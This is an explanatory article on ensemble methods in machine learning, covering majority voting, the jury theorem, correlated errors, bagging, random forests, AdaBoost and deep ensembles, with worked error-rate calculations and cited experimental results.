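# Ensemble methods in machine learning and the redundancy argument for error reduction

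## How a vote can be more accurate than the voters

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Its error rate is the share of new inputs that it puts in the wrong class. An ensemble is a set of predictors, called members, with a rule that combines their outputs into one answer. The simplest rule is the majority vote, which takes the answer that more than half of the members give. With many possible answers there may be no majority, so a plurality vote takes the most frequent answer instead. An ensemble often has a lower error rate than any of its members. Ensembles have been a standard tool since the 1990s in machine learning, where people fit programs to example data rather than write the programs' rules by hand.

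Redundancy is an engineering idea older than computers. Several parts do the same job, so that the system can be right when some of them are wrong. Developers of AI systems now apply redundancy to whole models and to modules, which are parts of a larger system that each have their own input and output. They expect that when one part makes a mistake, the others will catch it. How much error this removes depends at least as much on whether the parts err on the same inputs as on how often they err.

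### Twenty-one classifiers and a jury

A vote among three identical classifiers is pointless, since all three are wrong whenever one is. When three classifiers err on different inputs, the two that are right can outvote the one that is wrong. Dietterich's 2000 review, *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning*, illustrates this with 21 hypothetical classifiers that each err on 30% of inputs. Their errors are independent, meaning that knowing one classifier is wrong about an input gives no information about whether another is.

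With two classes, the majority is wrong when 11 or more of the 21 are wrong. The chance that exactly k of them are wrong is the number of ways to pick k members out of 21, times 0.3 for each wrong member and 0.7 for each right one:

P(k wrong) = C(21, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7²¹⁻ᵏ

For k = 11 there are 352,716 ways to pick the members, and the product comes to about 1.8%. Twelve wrong members add 0.6%, thirteen add 0.2%, and all larger numbers together add less than 0.1%. The total error rate is 2.6%, less than a tenth of the original 30%, even though no member has improved. This is because about six members are wrong on a typical input, and eleven or more rarely are.

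Voting increases error when members err more than half the time. By the same sum, members with a 70% error rate produce a majority that is wrong on 97.4% of inputs, the mirror image of the first result, because the vote amplifies whatever most members do and most are now wrong. When the error rate is just under one half, voting helps only modestly. Twenty-one independent members that err 45% of the time produce a majority that errs 32% of the time.

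The French mathematician and politician Condorcet published the general result, known as his jury theorem, in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states it for independent voters who all have the same chance of being right, which is above one half. The chance that the majority is right then rises each time the group grows from one odd size to the next, and it approaches certainty.

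The condition of equal ability matters in practice. If three independent classifiers have error rates of 10%, 30% and 30%, their majority is wrong 13.2% of the time, which is worse than the first classifier alone. Weighting the votes does not help either. When the first classifier disagrees with the other two, it is still more likely to be right (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081, against 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049), so the best possible weighting always gives the same answer as the first classifier. Dietterich wrote, after earlier work by Hansen and Salamon, that an ensemble beats each of its members if and only if the members are accurate (better than guessing) and diverse (wrong on different inputs). Those conditions are not sufficient when the members differ in quality. An ensemble should be compared with its single best member, because beating the average member is much easier.

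### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Condorcet's jurors vote once, but a computer performs long sequences of operations, each using the previous result, and small errors accumulate until the output is no better than a coin toss. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how far voting could limit those errors.

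His first construction runs three copies of a machine on the same data and passes their outputs to a "majority organ", a component that puts out whatever at least two of its three inputs carry. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, then at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. But the majority organ is an unreliable part too, and misfires with some probability ε. The final output is wrong if the organ works and most of its inputs are wrong, or if the inputs are fine and the organ misfires. Together:

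η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

When this is repeated at stage after stage, the error settles slightly above ε, as long as ε is below one sixth. An organ that misfires 8% of the time holds the error at roughly 10%. If ε is one sixth or more, each stage pushes the output closer to a coin toss. No number of copies gets the final error below ε, because a single organ delivers the final answer, so whatever counts the votes needs to be reliable too.

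To get around that limit, von Neumann replaced every wire with a bundle of wires. A bundle means "yes" when at least 93% of its wires are active and "no" when at most 7% are, and special stages push a drifting bundle back toward one of these extremes. With components that fail in 0.5% of operations, the chance of a malfunction falls from about 3% for bundles of 1,000 wires to two or three in ten billion for bundles of 10,000. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, and von Neumann called the technique impractical for existing technology.

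All of this assumes that components fail independently. Von Neumann made this assumption for simplicity and wrote that a model with dependent failures would be much more realistic. He also had to shuffle the lines of each bundle at random between stages to maintain independence within his design, because without shuffling, a circuit that feeds back into itself can preserve or even amplify its errors.

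### What happens when the members err together

Jurors who never talk to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they see the same evidence, and if it misleads one of them it will probably mislead the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the jury theorem that allows for this. In this version, voters are more often competent than not, but the shared evidence is misleading in some cases. The majority still becomes more accurate as the group grows, but its accuracy approaches a limit below 100%, equal to the share of cases in which the evidence is helpful plus half the share in which it is neutral. If the evidence misleads in 5% of cases and helps in the rest, an infinitely large jury is wrong 5% of the time.

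Statisticians use two terms, bias and variance, to measure the effect of shared mistakes. Suppose a program learns to estimate house prices from past sales. Its estimate for a particular house will vary with the sample of sales used to train it. Bias is the error in the average of these estimates across many samples, and variance is their mean squared distance from that average. Averaging several members trained by the same procedure does not change bias, because the average has the same expected value as any one member. *Random Forests*, a chapter in Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman's textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, points out that averaging such members can therefore improve accuracy only by reducing variance.

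How large is that gain? Let there be M members, each with variance σ², and let every pair have correlation ρ, where 0 means no linear association and 1 means that they always move together. The variance of their sum has M terms of size σ² from the members themselves and M(M − 1) terms of size ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by M² gives the variance of the average:

[Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²] / M² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

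Adding members shrinks the second term toward zero but does not change the first, so the variance cannot fall below ρσ². With ρ = 0.3, this limit is 30% of a single member's variance. Ten members reduce the variance to 37%, and a hundred reduce it to 30.7%.

A more convenient form of the result asks how many independent members would have given the same variance. For N members the answer is the effective number of votes:

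N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey sampling, where people in one household or town tend to give similar answers. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it for votes that are either right or wrong. As N grows, the effective number of independent votes levels off at 1/ρ, so with ρ = 0.5 a crowd of any size is equivalent to at most two independent votes. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), a theoretical paper about populations of small language models, points out that two experimenters can each add ten members and correctly report different results, one a gain and the other none, because their members have different ρ.

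Correlated errors can remove most of the benefit of voting. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine large language models (programs that generate text) from seven model families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. At that correlation, nine judges are worth 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar judges would never raise that above about 2.6. The judges' error rates averaged 32.5%, and the panel's was 28.0%. Kohli estimated by simulation that the panel's error rate would have been about 6% if the same judges had erred independently, even allowing for some items being harder than others. The best single judge had an error rate of 28.2%, almost the same as the panel's, with a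 ninth as many model calls. On the two other sets of sentences Kohli tried, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Choosing the best judge after seeing the scores makes it look slightly better than it is, but probably not by six points.

A plain binomial sum for nine independent members that each err 32.5% of the time gives a majority-vote error of about 13%. Kohli's independence prediction of 6% is lower partly because there are three labels, so wrong votes can split between two of them and the correct label can win with less than half the votes. The more wrong labels there are, the more independent voting should reduce error.

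For predicting how much a vote will improve accuracy, ρ should be the correlation between the models' errors, not between their outputs. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) uses outputs. It compares the variance of five models' vote counts (1.17) with the variance that independent votes would have had (0.38), and concludes that the five are equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations, with ρ at about 0.52. This measure also counts agreement on correct answers, so five models that made no errors would have ρ = 1.

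When three modules each err on 10% of inputs and do so independently, a majority vote is wrong if exactly two modules are wrong (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7%) or all three are (0.1%), which happens 2.8% of the time in total. If the modules always err together, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, and the two extra modules do not improve accuracy. Every failure in this second case is a common-mode failure, in which several modules fail at once from a shared cause.

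Between those extremes, ρ alone does not determine how often the majority fails. If each of the three modules errs on 10% of inputs and every pair has an error correlation of 0.5, any two modules are wrong together on 5.5% of inputs. If the third module is also wrong whenever two are, the majority fails on 5.5% of inputs. But with the same error rates and correlations, exactly two modules could be wrong on 13.5% of inputs, all three on 1%, and one alone on none. The majority then fails on 14.5% of inputs, more often than any single module. This second pattern is contrived, but it shows why the effective number of votes, which is exact for the variance of an average, is only a rough guide to the accuracy of a majority.

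### Why training produces members worth combining

The formulas take the members as given. Dietterich offered three reasons to expect that learning programs will produce useful ones.

One reason a vote can be more accurate than the voters is statistical. Training searches a space of possible classifiers, and when examples are scarce, many classifiers fit them equally well. Choosing only one risks choosing badly, and a vote over many of them lowers that risk. The benefit should shrink as data accumulate and fewer classifiers fit the examples equally well.

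A second reason is computational and applies even with plenty of data. Most training methods improve a model in small steps and can get stuck at one that no small step improves. Finding the best possible neural network or decision tree for a set of examples is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. Searches from different starting points get stuck at different models, and combining these models may come closer to the truth than any one of them.

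Voting can also help for a representational reason, which is that the program may be unable to express the true rule. A decision tree classifies inputs by testing one feature at a time. This divides the space of inputs into rectangles, so the tree can only approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase. A vote among trees with different staircases can follow the diagonal more closely. So besides cancelling its members' accidental errors, an ensemble can represent a rule that none of them can.

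These reasons all concern how a classifier is built from the training data. If the labels are systematically wrong, or the data lack the one measurement that would settle a case, every member of the ensemble has the same defect and voting does not correct it.

### Three arrangements that share a name

People use the word redundancy for systems that need different numbers of parts to work. In a majority vote, all parts answer the same question and more than half must be right. In a parallel system, one working part is enough. Hillier (2021), a textbook on operations research, gives the example of a car that stops if either its front or its rear brakes work. A chain, which engineers call a series system, fails as soon as one part fails, according to the reliability handbook of NIST, the US standards institute.

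Hillier's general scheme covers them all. A "k out of n" system works if at least k of its n parts do, so a parallel system has k = 1, a chain has k = n, and a majority of three has k = 2. For three parts that each fail 10% of the time, the failure rates are:

| Arrangement | Parts that must work | Independent failures | Parts always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 1 of 3 | 0.1% | 10% |
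| Majority vote | 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 10% |
| Chain | 3 of 3 | 27.1% | 10% |

Independence between failures cuts the parallel system's failure rate by a factor of a hundred, but the vote's by a factor of less than four. It raises the chain's failure rate, because failures that are spread out spoil more runs than failures that coincide.

An AI system can look parallel without being so. A car's front brakes still work when a rear brake fails, but if three models give three different answers and one is right, something has to select the right one. A dependable check can reduce the error rate to as low as the all-wrong rate, which is the share of inputs on which every member is wrong. If there is no such check, the designer has to fall back on voting.

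The same arrangement can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. If three smoke detectors are wired so that any one of them can sound the alarm, the system misses a fire only when all three miss it, but it gives a false alarm whenever any one of them does. If each detector independently misses 10% of fires and mistakes steam for smoke 10% of the time, the system misses 0.1% of fires and is set off by steam 27.1% of the time.

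AI systems with several modules are often chains. For example, one module transcribes speech, another translates the text, and a third answers the question in it. Each module does a different job and none can replace another, so having many parts does not make the system redundant. Each extra module is another place to fail, and the losses grow with the length of the chain.

From the decision trees of the 1990s to the multi-agent systems of 2026, the case for redundancy in AI has been that a system built from several models or modules will err much less than the best single one, because when one part is wrong the others will usually be right. This case rests on the first two arrangements and on an expectation about errors. As Kohli describes it for panels of judges, models from different providers, with different training data, should make different mistakes, so a vote among them should be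 robust. Testing this requires four figures: the members' error rate, the ensemble's error rate, the rate that independent errors would have given, and the error rate of the best single alternative at similar cost.

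## Decision trees: bagging, random forests and AdaBoost

Much of the early experimental work on ensembles used decision trees. They are quick to train. A small change in the training data can produce a very different tree, and this weakness suits them to voting.

### Why trees change so easily

One data set from the early studies describes heart attack patients at a San Diego hospital, with blood pressure, age and other measurements from the first 24 hours. The task is to predict who will die within 30 days. A tree might first test whether blood pressure is below some value, then test age in one group and a symptom in the other. The learning program chooses each test by trying every feature and cut-off and keeping the one that best separates survivors from patients who died. It repeats this within each group until the groups are pure or too small to split. A last step, called pruning, usually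 removes branches that seem to reflect accidents of the sample.

The program never reconsiders a split. If blood pressure and age are almost equally good for the first split, replacing a few patients in the training data can change which one is chosen. Every later test then works on different groups and may change too. Ali and Pazzani (1995), in *On the Link between Error Correlation and Error Reduction*, counted exact ties during training. On a wine data set, each chosen test had an average of 14 equally good alternatives.

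### Bagging

Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, proposed growing many trees from altered copies of one training set and letting them vote. The name is short for "bootstrap aggregating". The procedure is:

1. From N training examples, draw N at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. This bootstrap sample contains some examples several times and misses about 37% of them, since (1 − 1/N)ᴺ is close to 1/e.
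2. Grow a tree on the sample.
3. Repeat both steps, 50 times in Breiman's classification experiments.
4. Classify new inputs by a plurality vote of the trees.

Breiman's explanation starts from an ideal case in which each tree has its own fresh training set. Two patients with identical measurements can have different outcomes, so suppose that an input's correct class is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. If 60% of trees predict A, a single tree is right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The majority vote always picks A and is right with probability 0.9, the best any classifier can do. The vote reaches this accuracy as long as most trees predict the more likely class, even by a narrow margin. But if only 40% of trees predict A, the vote always picks B, and accuracy drops from 0.42 for a single tree to 0.10 for the vote.

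On seven small data sets, the error rate of 50 bagged trees was 6% to 43% lower than a single pruned tree's. On a simulated task called waveform, the error fell from 29.1% to 19.3%. No classifier can get below 14% on that task because the classes overlap, so bagging removed about two-thirds of the avoidable error. The largest relative drop was on the heart attack data, from 4.9% to 2.8%, but both rates are probably too low. The data contained nine copies of each patient who died, to balance the classes, so copies of the same patient could land in both the training and test sets.

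Breiman also tried four larger data sets, where the error rate fell by 19% to 77%. The 77% reduction, on space shuttle data, was a drop from only nine mistakes to two in 14,500 test cases (0.062% to 0.014%). The drop from 12.6% to 6.4% on 5,000 test cases of distorted capital letters is stronger evidence.

Most of the benefit comes from the first few trees. On the waveform dataset, ten trees reduced the error to 21.8% and 25 trees to 19.4%, while 50 and 100 trees both gave 19.3%. Trees with separate training sets would probably have come closer to 14%. Bagged trees are all trained on samples drawn from the same 300 examples, so anything misleading about those examples affects most of the trees.

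Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, built an artificial task that isolates this problem. Each input has seven bits, and each bit independently matches the correct label 90% of the time. The learning program picks the bit that best predicts the labels in its training set, so every classifier it produces errs 10% of the time. If each classifier had a fresh training set, the program would pick all seven bits equally often, and a large vote would be wrong about 0.3% of the time, the same as seven independent classifiers. But bagging 200 classifiers from one set of 500 examples gave an error rate of 5.6%. In any one training set, a few bits match the labels slightly better by chance. The same bits tend to match better in the bootstrap samples drawn from that set, so they get most of the votes.

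Bagging does not reduce the error of learners that are already stable. A nearest-neighbor classifier gives a new input the label of the most similar training example. When Breiman bagged 100 of these classifiers on six data sets, the error rates changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Each training example appears in about 63% of bootstrap samples, so most of the classifiers have the overall nearest neighbor and outvote the rest. Nearest neighbor beat the single tree on three of the six data sets, so it is a fair candidate for the best single alternative to an ensemble, but bagged trees beat both on all six.

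### Random forests

Bagged trees still resemble one another. If blood pressure is clearly the best first test in the full data, it will be the best in most bootstrap samples too. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) describes a method that reduces this similarity. Each tree still gets its own bootstrap sample, but at every split the algorithm draws a few features at random and chooses the best test among those. When blood pressure is not drawn for the first split, the tree starts with another feature. This makes individual trees somewhat worse, but their errors coincide less often.

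To find how many features the program should draw, Breiman tried every number from 1 to 50 on sonar data with 60 features. Beyond about four, the trees stopped improving but their correlation kept rising. The forest did best with roughly four to eight features, and its error rose slowly after that. On a larger set of satellite images, the trees kept improving as their correlation rose, and the forest's error fell slightly.

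Breiman expressed the trade-off as a bound. For a given input, the margin is the share of trees that vote for the correct class minus the share that vote for the most popular wrong class. The forest errs when the margin is negative. Let s be the average margin over all inputs, which Breiman called the strength of the trees, and let ρ̄ be the average correlation between the margins of two individual trees. Then:

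forest error ≤ ρ̄(1 − s²)/s²

The margin is negative only if it falls more than s below its average. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity falls far from its mean, caps the probability of this at the variance of the margin divided by s². For a single tree, the margin on any input is 1, 0 or −1, so its variance is at most 1 − s². Averaging over many trees reduces the variance to at most ρ̄(1 − s²), by the same reasoning that showed the variance of an average cannot fall below ρσ².

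With two classes, s is 1 minus twice the trees' average error rate, so trees that err 20% of the time have s = 0.6. If ρ̄ is 0.05, the forest's error is at most 0.05 × 0.64/0.36 = 8.9%. If ρ̄ is 0.3, the bound is 53%, which is useless as a prediction. Breiman expected the bound to be loose and recommended the ratio ρ̄/s², where smaller is better, as a guide to how a forest works.

An artificial task with ten classes and 1,000 weakly informative features shows how inaccurate the individual trees in a good forest can be. With 25 features drawn at each split, the average tree erred on 60% of inputs, but a forest of 2,000 trees erred on only 2.8%. That tree error rate would make a vote between two classes unreliable, but here the wrong votes were spread over nine classes. Strength was 0.28 and correlation 0.065, which gives an upper bound of 76% on the forest's error. The lowest achievable error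 was 1.0%, and naive Bayes, a simple single classifier suited to how Breiman generated the data, had an error rate of 6.2%.

Both of Breiman's papers use several of the same real data sets, so a forest's error can be compared with a conventional tree's. The table gives error rates in percent for four of the smaller sets. The last column gives the error predicted for 100 trees as accurate as those in the forest if their errors were independent.

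| Data set | Single pruned tree | 50 bagged trees | Average tree in the forest | Forest of 100 trees | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.9 | under 0.1 |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 11.2 | 7.9 | 12.7 | 7.1 | under 0.1 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 24.2 | under 0.1 |
| Glass type | 30.4 | 23.6 | 36.9 | 20.6 | under 0.5 |

On the diabetes data, the forest was nine percentage points more accurate than its own trees but only one point more accurate than the pruned tree. The trees in a forest are less accurate than conventional trees by design, so comparing the forest with its own trees overstates the benefit of the ensemble.

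The error rates predicted by assuming independent errors are far too low on all four data sets. On diabetes, probably no method could have come much closer to the prediction. The best of 22 classifiers in an earlier comparison had an error rate of 22.3%, which suggests that the eight measurements for each patient are often not enough to determine the diagnosis.

The limit is simpler for numerical predictions. If the trees are right on average, the forest's mean squared error is at most ρ̄ times that of its trees, where ρ̄ is now the correlation between two trees' errors. Breiman estimated ρ̄ at between 0.41 and 0.56 across eight data sets. On Boston house prices, the trees had a mean squared error of 26.3 and the forest 10.2. Averaging 100 trees with independent errors would have reduced the mean squared error to about 0.3.

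### AdaBoost

Bagging and random forests train all their members in the same way and rely on chance to make them differ. AdaBoost trains its members one after another, and each new member concentrates on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Freund and Schapire introduced the method in 1995 and gave the journal account in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* (1997). AdaBoost belongs to a family of methods called boosting, which grew out of the theoretical question of whether a learner that does only slightly better than guessing can always be turned into an accurate one.

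For two classes, the algorithm in Freund and Schapire's *A Short Introduction to Boosting* (1999) runs as follows:

1. Give each of the m training examples the weight 1/m.
2. Train a classifier on the weighted examples. Let ε be the total weight of the examples it gets wrong.
3. Give this classifier a vote of size α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).
4. Multiply the weight of each example it got wrong by e^α and of each example it got right by e^−α. Then rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
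5. Go back to step 2 for as many rounds as desired. The final answer is the class with the larger total vote.

If ε = 0.3, the classifier gets a vote of ½ ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.42. Step 4 multiplies the weights of the misclassified examples by 1.53, which raises their total from 0.30 to 0.458, and the weights of the correctly classified ones by 0.65, which lowers their total from 0.70 to 0.458. After rescaling, each group has half the weight. The classifier just trained is therefore no better than chance on the new weights, and the next one has to differ from it to do better. AdaBoost forces its members to differ in this way, whereas bagging relies on random sampling to make them differ.

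The total weight before rescaling was 0.917, which is 2√(0.3 × 0.7). The same quantity appears in Freund and Schapire's guarantee for the final vote:

training error ≤ ∏ 2√(εₜ(1 − εₜ))

where εₜ is the error in round t and the product runs over all rounds. To see why this holds, start every example at 1 and apply the multiplications of step 4 without the rescaling. An example that the final vote gets wrong ends at 1 or more, because the members that misclassified it had at least as much voting power as the members that got it right. The average over all examples is exactly the product on the right. The share of examples that the vote gets wrong cannot be larger than that average.

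If the weighted error ε is 0.3 in every round, each round multiplies AdaBoost's bound on training error by 0.917, and 53 rounds bring it below 1%. At ε = 0.45 the factor is 0.995, and the same result takes 917 rounds. The bound does not assume that the members' errors are independent. Each member only has to do better than random guessing on the training examples as reweighted by earlier rounds, which gets harder as the weight concentrates on difficult examples.

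The guarantee covers only the training examples, and a classifier that fits those perfectly can still do badly on new inputs. In practice AdaBoost often did well on new inputs too. On the letter data, Schapire and colleagues measured a test error of 13.8% for a single tree, 6.6% for 1,000 bagged trees and 3.1% for 1,000 boosted trees. The boosted ensemble made no mistakes on its training data after five trees, but its test error kept falling as more trees were added, from 8.4% at five trees to 3.1% at 1,000.

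Schapire and colleagues explained this using margins. After five trees, 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5, and after 100 trees none did. They proved an upper bound on test error that falls as training margins grow and does not depend on the number of ensemble members, though it is too loose for numerical predictions.

AdaBoost can also remove errors that bagging leaves in place. On an artificial task called ringnorm, a single "stump" (a tree with one test) was wrong 40.6% of the time. Bagged stumps were wrong 41.4% of the time, because they all had the same limitation, but boosted stumps were wrong 12.2% of the time. Boosting cut the bias from 32.3 to 2.7 percentage points and raised the variance slightly, from 6.7 to 8.0, under one of several definitions of bias and variance that statisticians have proposed for classifiers. A weighted vote of stumps can follow a boundary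 that no single stump can, and the reweighting favors stumps that correct the remaining errors.

### What wrong labels do to each method

*An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees* (Dietterich, 1999) compares bagging and AdaBoost with randomization, which trains every tree on the full data but picks the test at each split at random from the 20 best. Dietterich ran all three methods on 33 tasks with the tree-growing program C4.5, using 200 trees for bagging and randomization and up to 100 for AdaBoost.

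AdaBoost was significantly better than a single tree on 17 of the 33 tasks, randomization on 14 and bagging on 11. None was significantly worse on any task. AdaBoost beat bagging on eight tasks and lost on one. Dietterich cautioned that the statistical test used for most of these tasks finds too many differences, so the ties are more trustworthy than the wins. Even if all the wins are real, each ensemble had no detectable advantage over a single tree on about half the tasks or more.

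Dietterich then took nine tasks on which the methods had differed and gave wrong labels to a randomly chosen share of the examples. The table shows each method's wins, losses and ties against a single tree.

| Wrong labels | AdaBoost | Bagging | Randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6–0–3 | 4–0–5 | 5–0–4 |
| 5% | 3–3–3 | 6–0–3 | 5–2–2 |
| 10% | 2–3–4 | 5–0–4 | 4–1–4 |
| 20% | 3–6–0 | 7–0–2 | 5–2–2 |

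With 20% of the training labels wrong, AdaBoost went from the best of the three methods to worse than a single tree on most of the tasks. AdaBoost increases the weight of every misclassified example, whether it is hard or mislabeled. Sensible classifiers keep disagreeing with a false label, so the weight of a mislabeled example keeps growing. On a medical data set with 2,800 training examples, 560 of them mislabeled, Dietterich found that these 560 examples soon had half the total weight. Many of the trees grown on those weights performed close to random guessing.

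Bagging tolerated label noise much better. Dietterich suggested that this was because each bootstrap sample omits over a third of the examples, including some of the mislabeled ones, so different wrong labels affect different trees. Bagged trees disagreed more as the noise increased, but he did not confirm that this explained bagging's better performance. Each randomized tree is trained on every wrong label, and noise did not make these trees more varied.

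Random forests, which use bagging, are also fairly robust to label noise. In *Random Forests*, Breiman changed 5% of the training labels in nine data sets. In relative terms, AdaBoost's error rate rose by 43% on the breast cancer data and 49% on the congressional votes data, while the forest's rose by 2% and 6%. The forest's increase was below 8% on every data set. AdaBoost's varied widely and was under 2% on the glass data.

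These experiments also show that disagreement is a poor guide to an ensemble's quality. On a DNA splicing task, AdaBoost's trees disagreed with one another more than the randomized trees did, but many of them were inaccurate. The randomized ensemble had the lower error rate, 3.9% against 5.0%.

### Do less correlated errors go with larger gains?

Ali and Pazzani grew ensembles of 11 trees, choosing at random among tests nearly as good as the best one. The ensemble's vote was significantly more accurate than a single tree on 72% of 29 data sets and not significantly different on the rest. The gains varied widely. On the iris flower data, the error rose from 4.9% to 5.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. On tic-tac-toe positions, it fell from 15.8% to 5.2%, whereas a majority vote of 11 independent trees, each with a 15.8% error, would have had an error of about 0.3%.

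For each ensemble, Ali and Pazzani measured how often two of its trees gave the same wrong answer to a test example, averaged over all pairs. They compared this rate with the ratio of the ensemble's error to the single tree's. Voting helped significantly in 163 cases across ten training-set sizes. In those cases, the rate of shared errors accounted for 49% of the variation in the gain, and ensembles with fewer shared errors gained more.

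This supports the theory, but less firmly than the number of cases suggests. The analysis left out the cases in which voting made no significant difference, which would have been especially informative tests of the theory. Many of the 163 cases use the same data at different training-set sizes, so they are not separate observations. The measure also rises when trees are less accurate, even if their errors are independent. And because it counts pairs, it cannot fully determine how often six or more of 11 trees are wrong together, which prevents a correct majority.

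Ali and Pazzani also looked at why some data sets produce less correlated trees. Several of the largest gains came on data with many ties between candidate tests. A program that grows one tree has to pick one of the tied tests arbitrarily, while an ensemble can try several. But large gains did not require many ties, since the tic-tac-toe data set had few and still showed a large gain.

An ensemble can do better than it would if its members erred independently. If three members each err on 10% of inputs and no two err on the same input, their majority vote is always right, whereas independent errors would give it an error rate of 2.8%. AdaBoost's reweighting pushes members toward erring on different inputs.

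### Theory: bagging and votes of three

Learning theorists have worked out how much voting helps when the labels contain no noise, even though members trained on overlapping parts of the same data might be expected to make similar mistakes. They assume that the correct labels follow some rule from a known family, and that the learner can always find a rule in the family that fits its training examples perfectly. The family's VC dimension, d, measures its richness as the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. With m examples, the worst-case error of a single fitted rule shrinks roughly as (d/m) × log(m/d). The best known lower limit for any method was d/m, without the logarithm, and for decades nobody knew whether a learner could reach it.

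In 2016, Hanneke found an algorithm whose error guarantee is optimal up to a constant factor. It takes a majority vote of rules fitted to carefully chosen, overlapping parts of the data. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that ordinary bagging is optimal in the same sense. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/m, where d is the VC dimension and m is the number of training examples, as long as there are at least 18 ln(2m/δ) bootstrap samples. For 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, that is about 230 classifiers, compared with about 1,500 for Hanneke's algorithm.

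In the proof for Hanneke's algorithm, the useful differences between classifiers come from data that one trains on and another never sees. Suppose classifier A never sees a portion of the data, while classifier B trains on all of that portion. The examples there that A misclassifies are a random sample of A's mistakes. B fits every one of them correctly, so it will rarely be wrong on new inputs where A is wrong. Larsen needed a different argument for bagging, because many bootstrap samples taken together leave almost no example out.

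Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, proved that a majority vote of just three classifiers, each fitted to a separate third of the data, has optimal expected error. A single fitted classifier provably cannot achieve this. They conjectured that the stronger guarantee, optimal error with probability 1 − δ, also holds, and *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026) proved it.

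These theorems describe, up to unspecified constants, how fast error shrinks as data accumulate. They do not predict the gain on a particular data set, and they assume that every label is correct. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) extends the analysis of bagging to inputs that someone may have perturbed, but still assumes that some rule in the family gets every case right.

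### Tree ensembles on tabular data

Tree ensembles have remained useful mainly for tabular data, where each row is a case and each column a feature. Which ensemble is used often matters less than using one. Banfield, Hall and colleagues tested bagging and seven other methods on 57 data sets in *A Comparison of Decision Tree Ensemble Creation Techniques*. The best method was significantly more accurate than bagging on only eight of them. Differences too small to detect on one data set can still add up across many, and boosting and random forests had better average ranks than bagging over all 57.

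The most common form of boosting today is gradient boosting, in which each new tree predicts the error left by the sum of the earlier trees. In 2025 Erickson and colleagues launched TabArena, a benchmark for tabular data with a maintained public leaderboard. In its first results, gradient-boosted trees were still strong contenders, but neural networks had caught up with them when given more computing time and when several versions of a network were combined. Foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on many other tables, did best on smaller data sets.

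Ensembles that mixed different kinds of model were more accurate than any one kind. But some neural networks received too much weight in these mixtures, because they had overfitted the validation data used to set the weights.

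## Neural networks trained from different random starts

A neural network is a program with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps so that the predictions fit the training examples better. Two networks with the same design and training data but different random starts end up with different weights and make partly different mistakes.

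A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks trained from different random starts. Each network assigns a probability to every class, and the ensemble averages these probabilities and picks the class with the highest average. Unlike a vote, averaging takes the networks' confidence into account. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 90% and two others give it 40%, with "dog" as the only alternative, a vote goes two to one for "dog". The average probability of "cat" is 57%, so the ensemble picks "cat".

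### Accuracy and confidence

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table shows the error rate and the log loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Log loss is high when a network gives a high probability to a wrong class.

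| Networks | Error rate | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

Combining five networks removed about 14% of the errors. If the five had made errors independently, a majority vote would have been wrong on 7.6% of the photographs, and a plurality vote on fewer. The ensemble therefore achieved about a fifth of the reduction that independent errors would have given. The experiment did not test a single network five times as large.

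Bagging made these ensembles worse, probably because it trains each network on fewer distinct examples, and neural networks usually need all the data they can get. The random starting weights and random order of examples already made the networks different enough.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mainly wanted to improve calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct. Single networks tend to be overconfident, especially on inputs unlike their training data. The researchers trained networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters, for which no answer could be right. As they added networks, the averaged probabilities for letters spread more evenly across the digits, because different networks were confident in different digits. The networks' predictions agreed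 most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network and averages the results, gave more confident wrong answers on the letters than the ensemble did. Someone who acted only on high-confidence predictions would have made fewer mistakes with the ensemble. Five members remain a common choice, according to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), because the computation required grows in proportion to the number of networks while the gains diminish.

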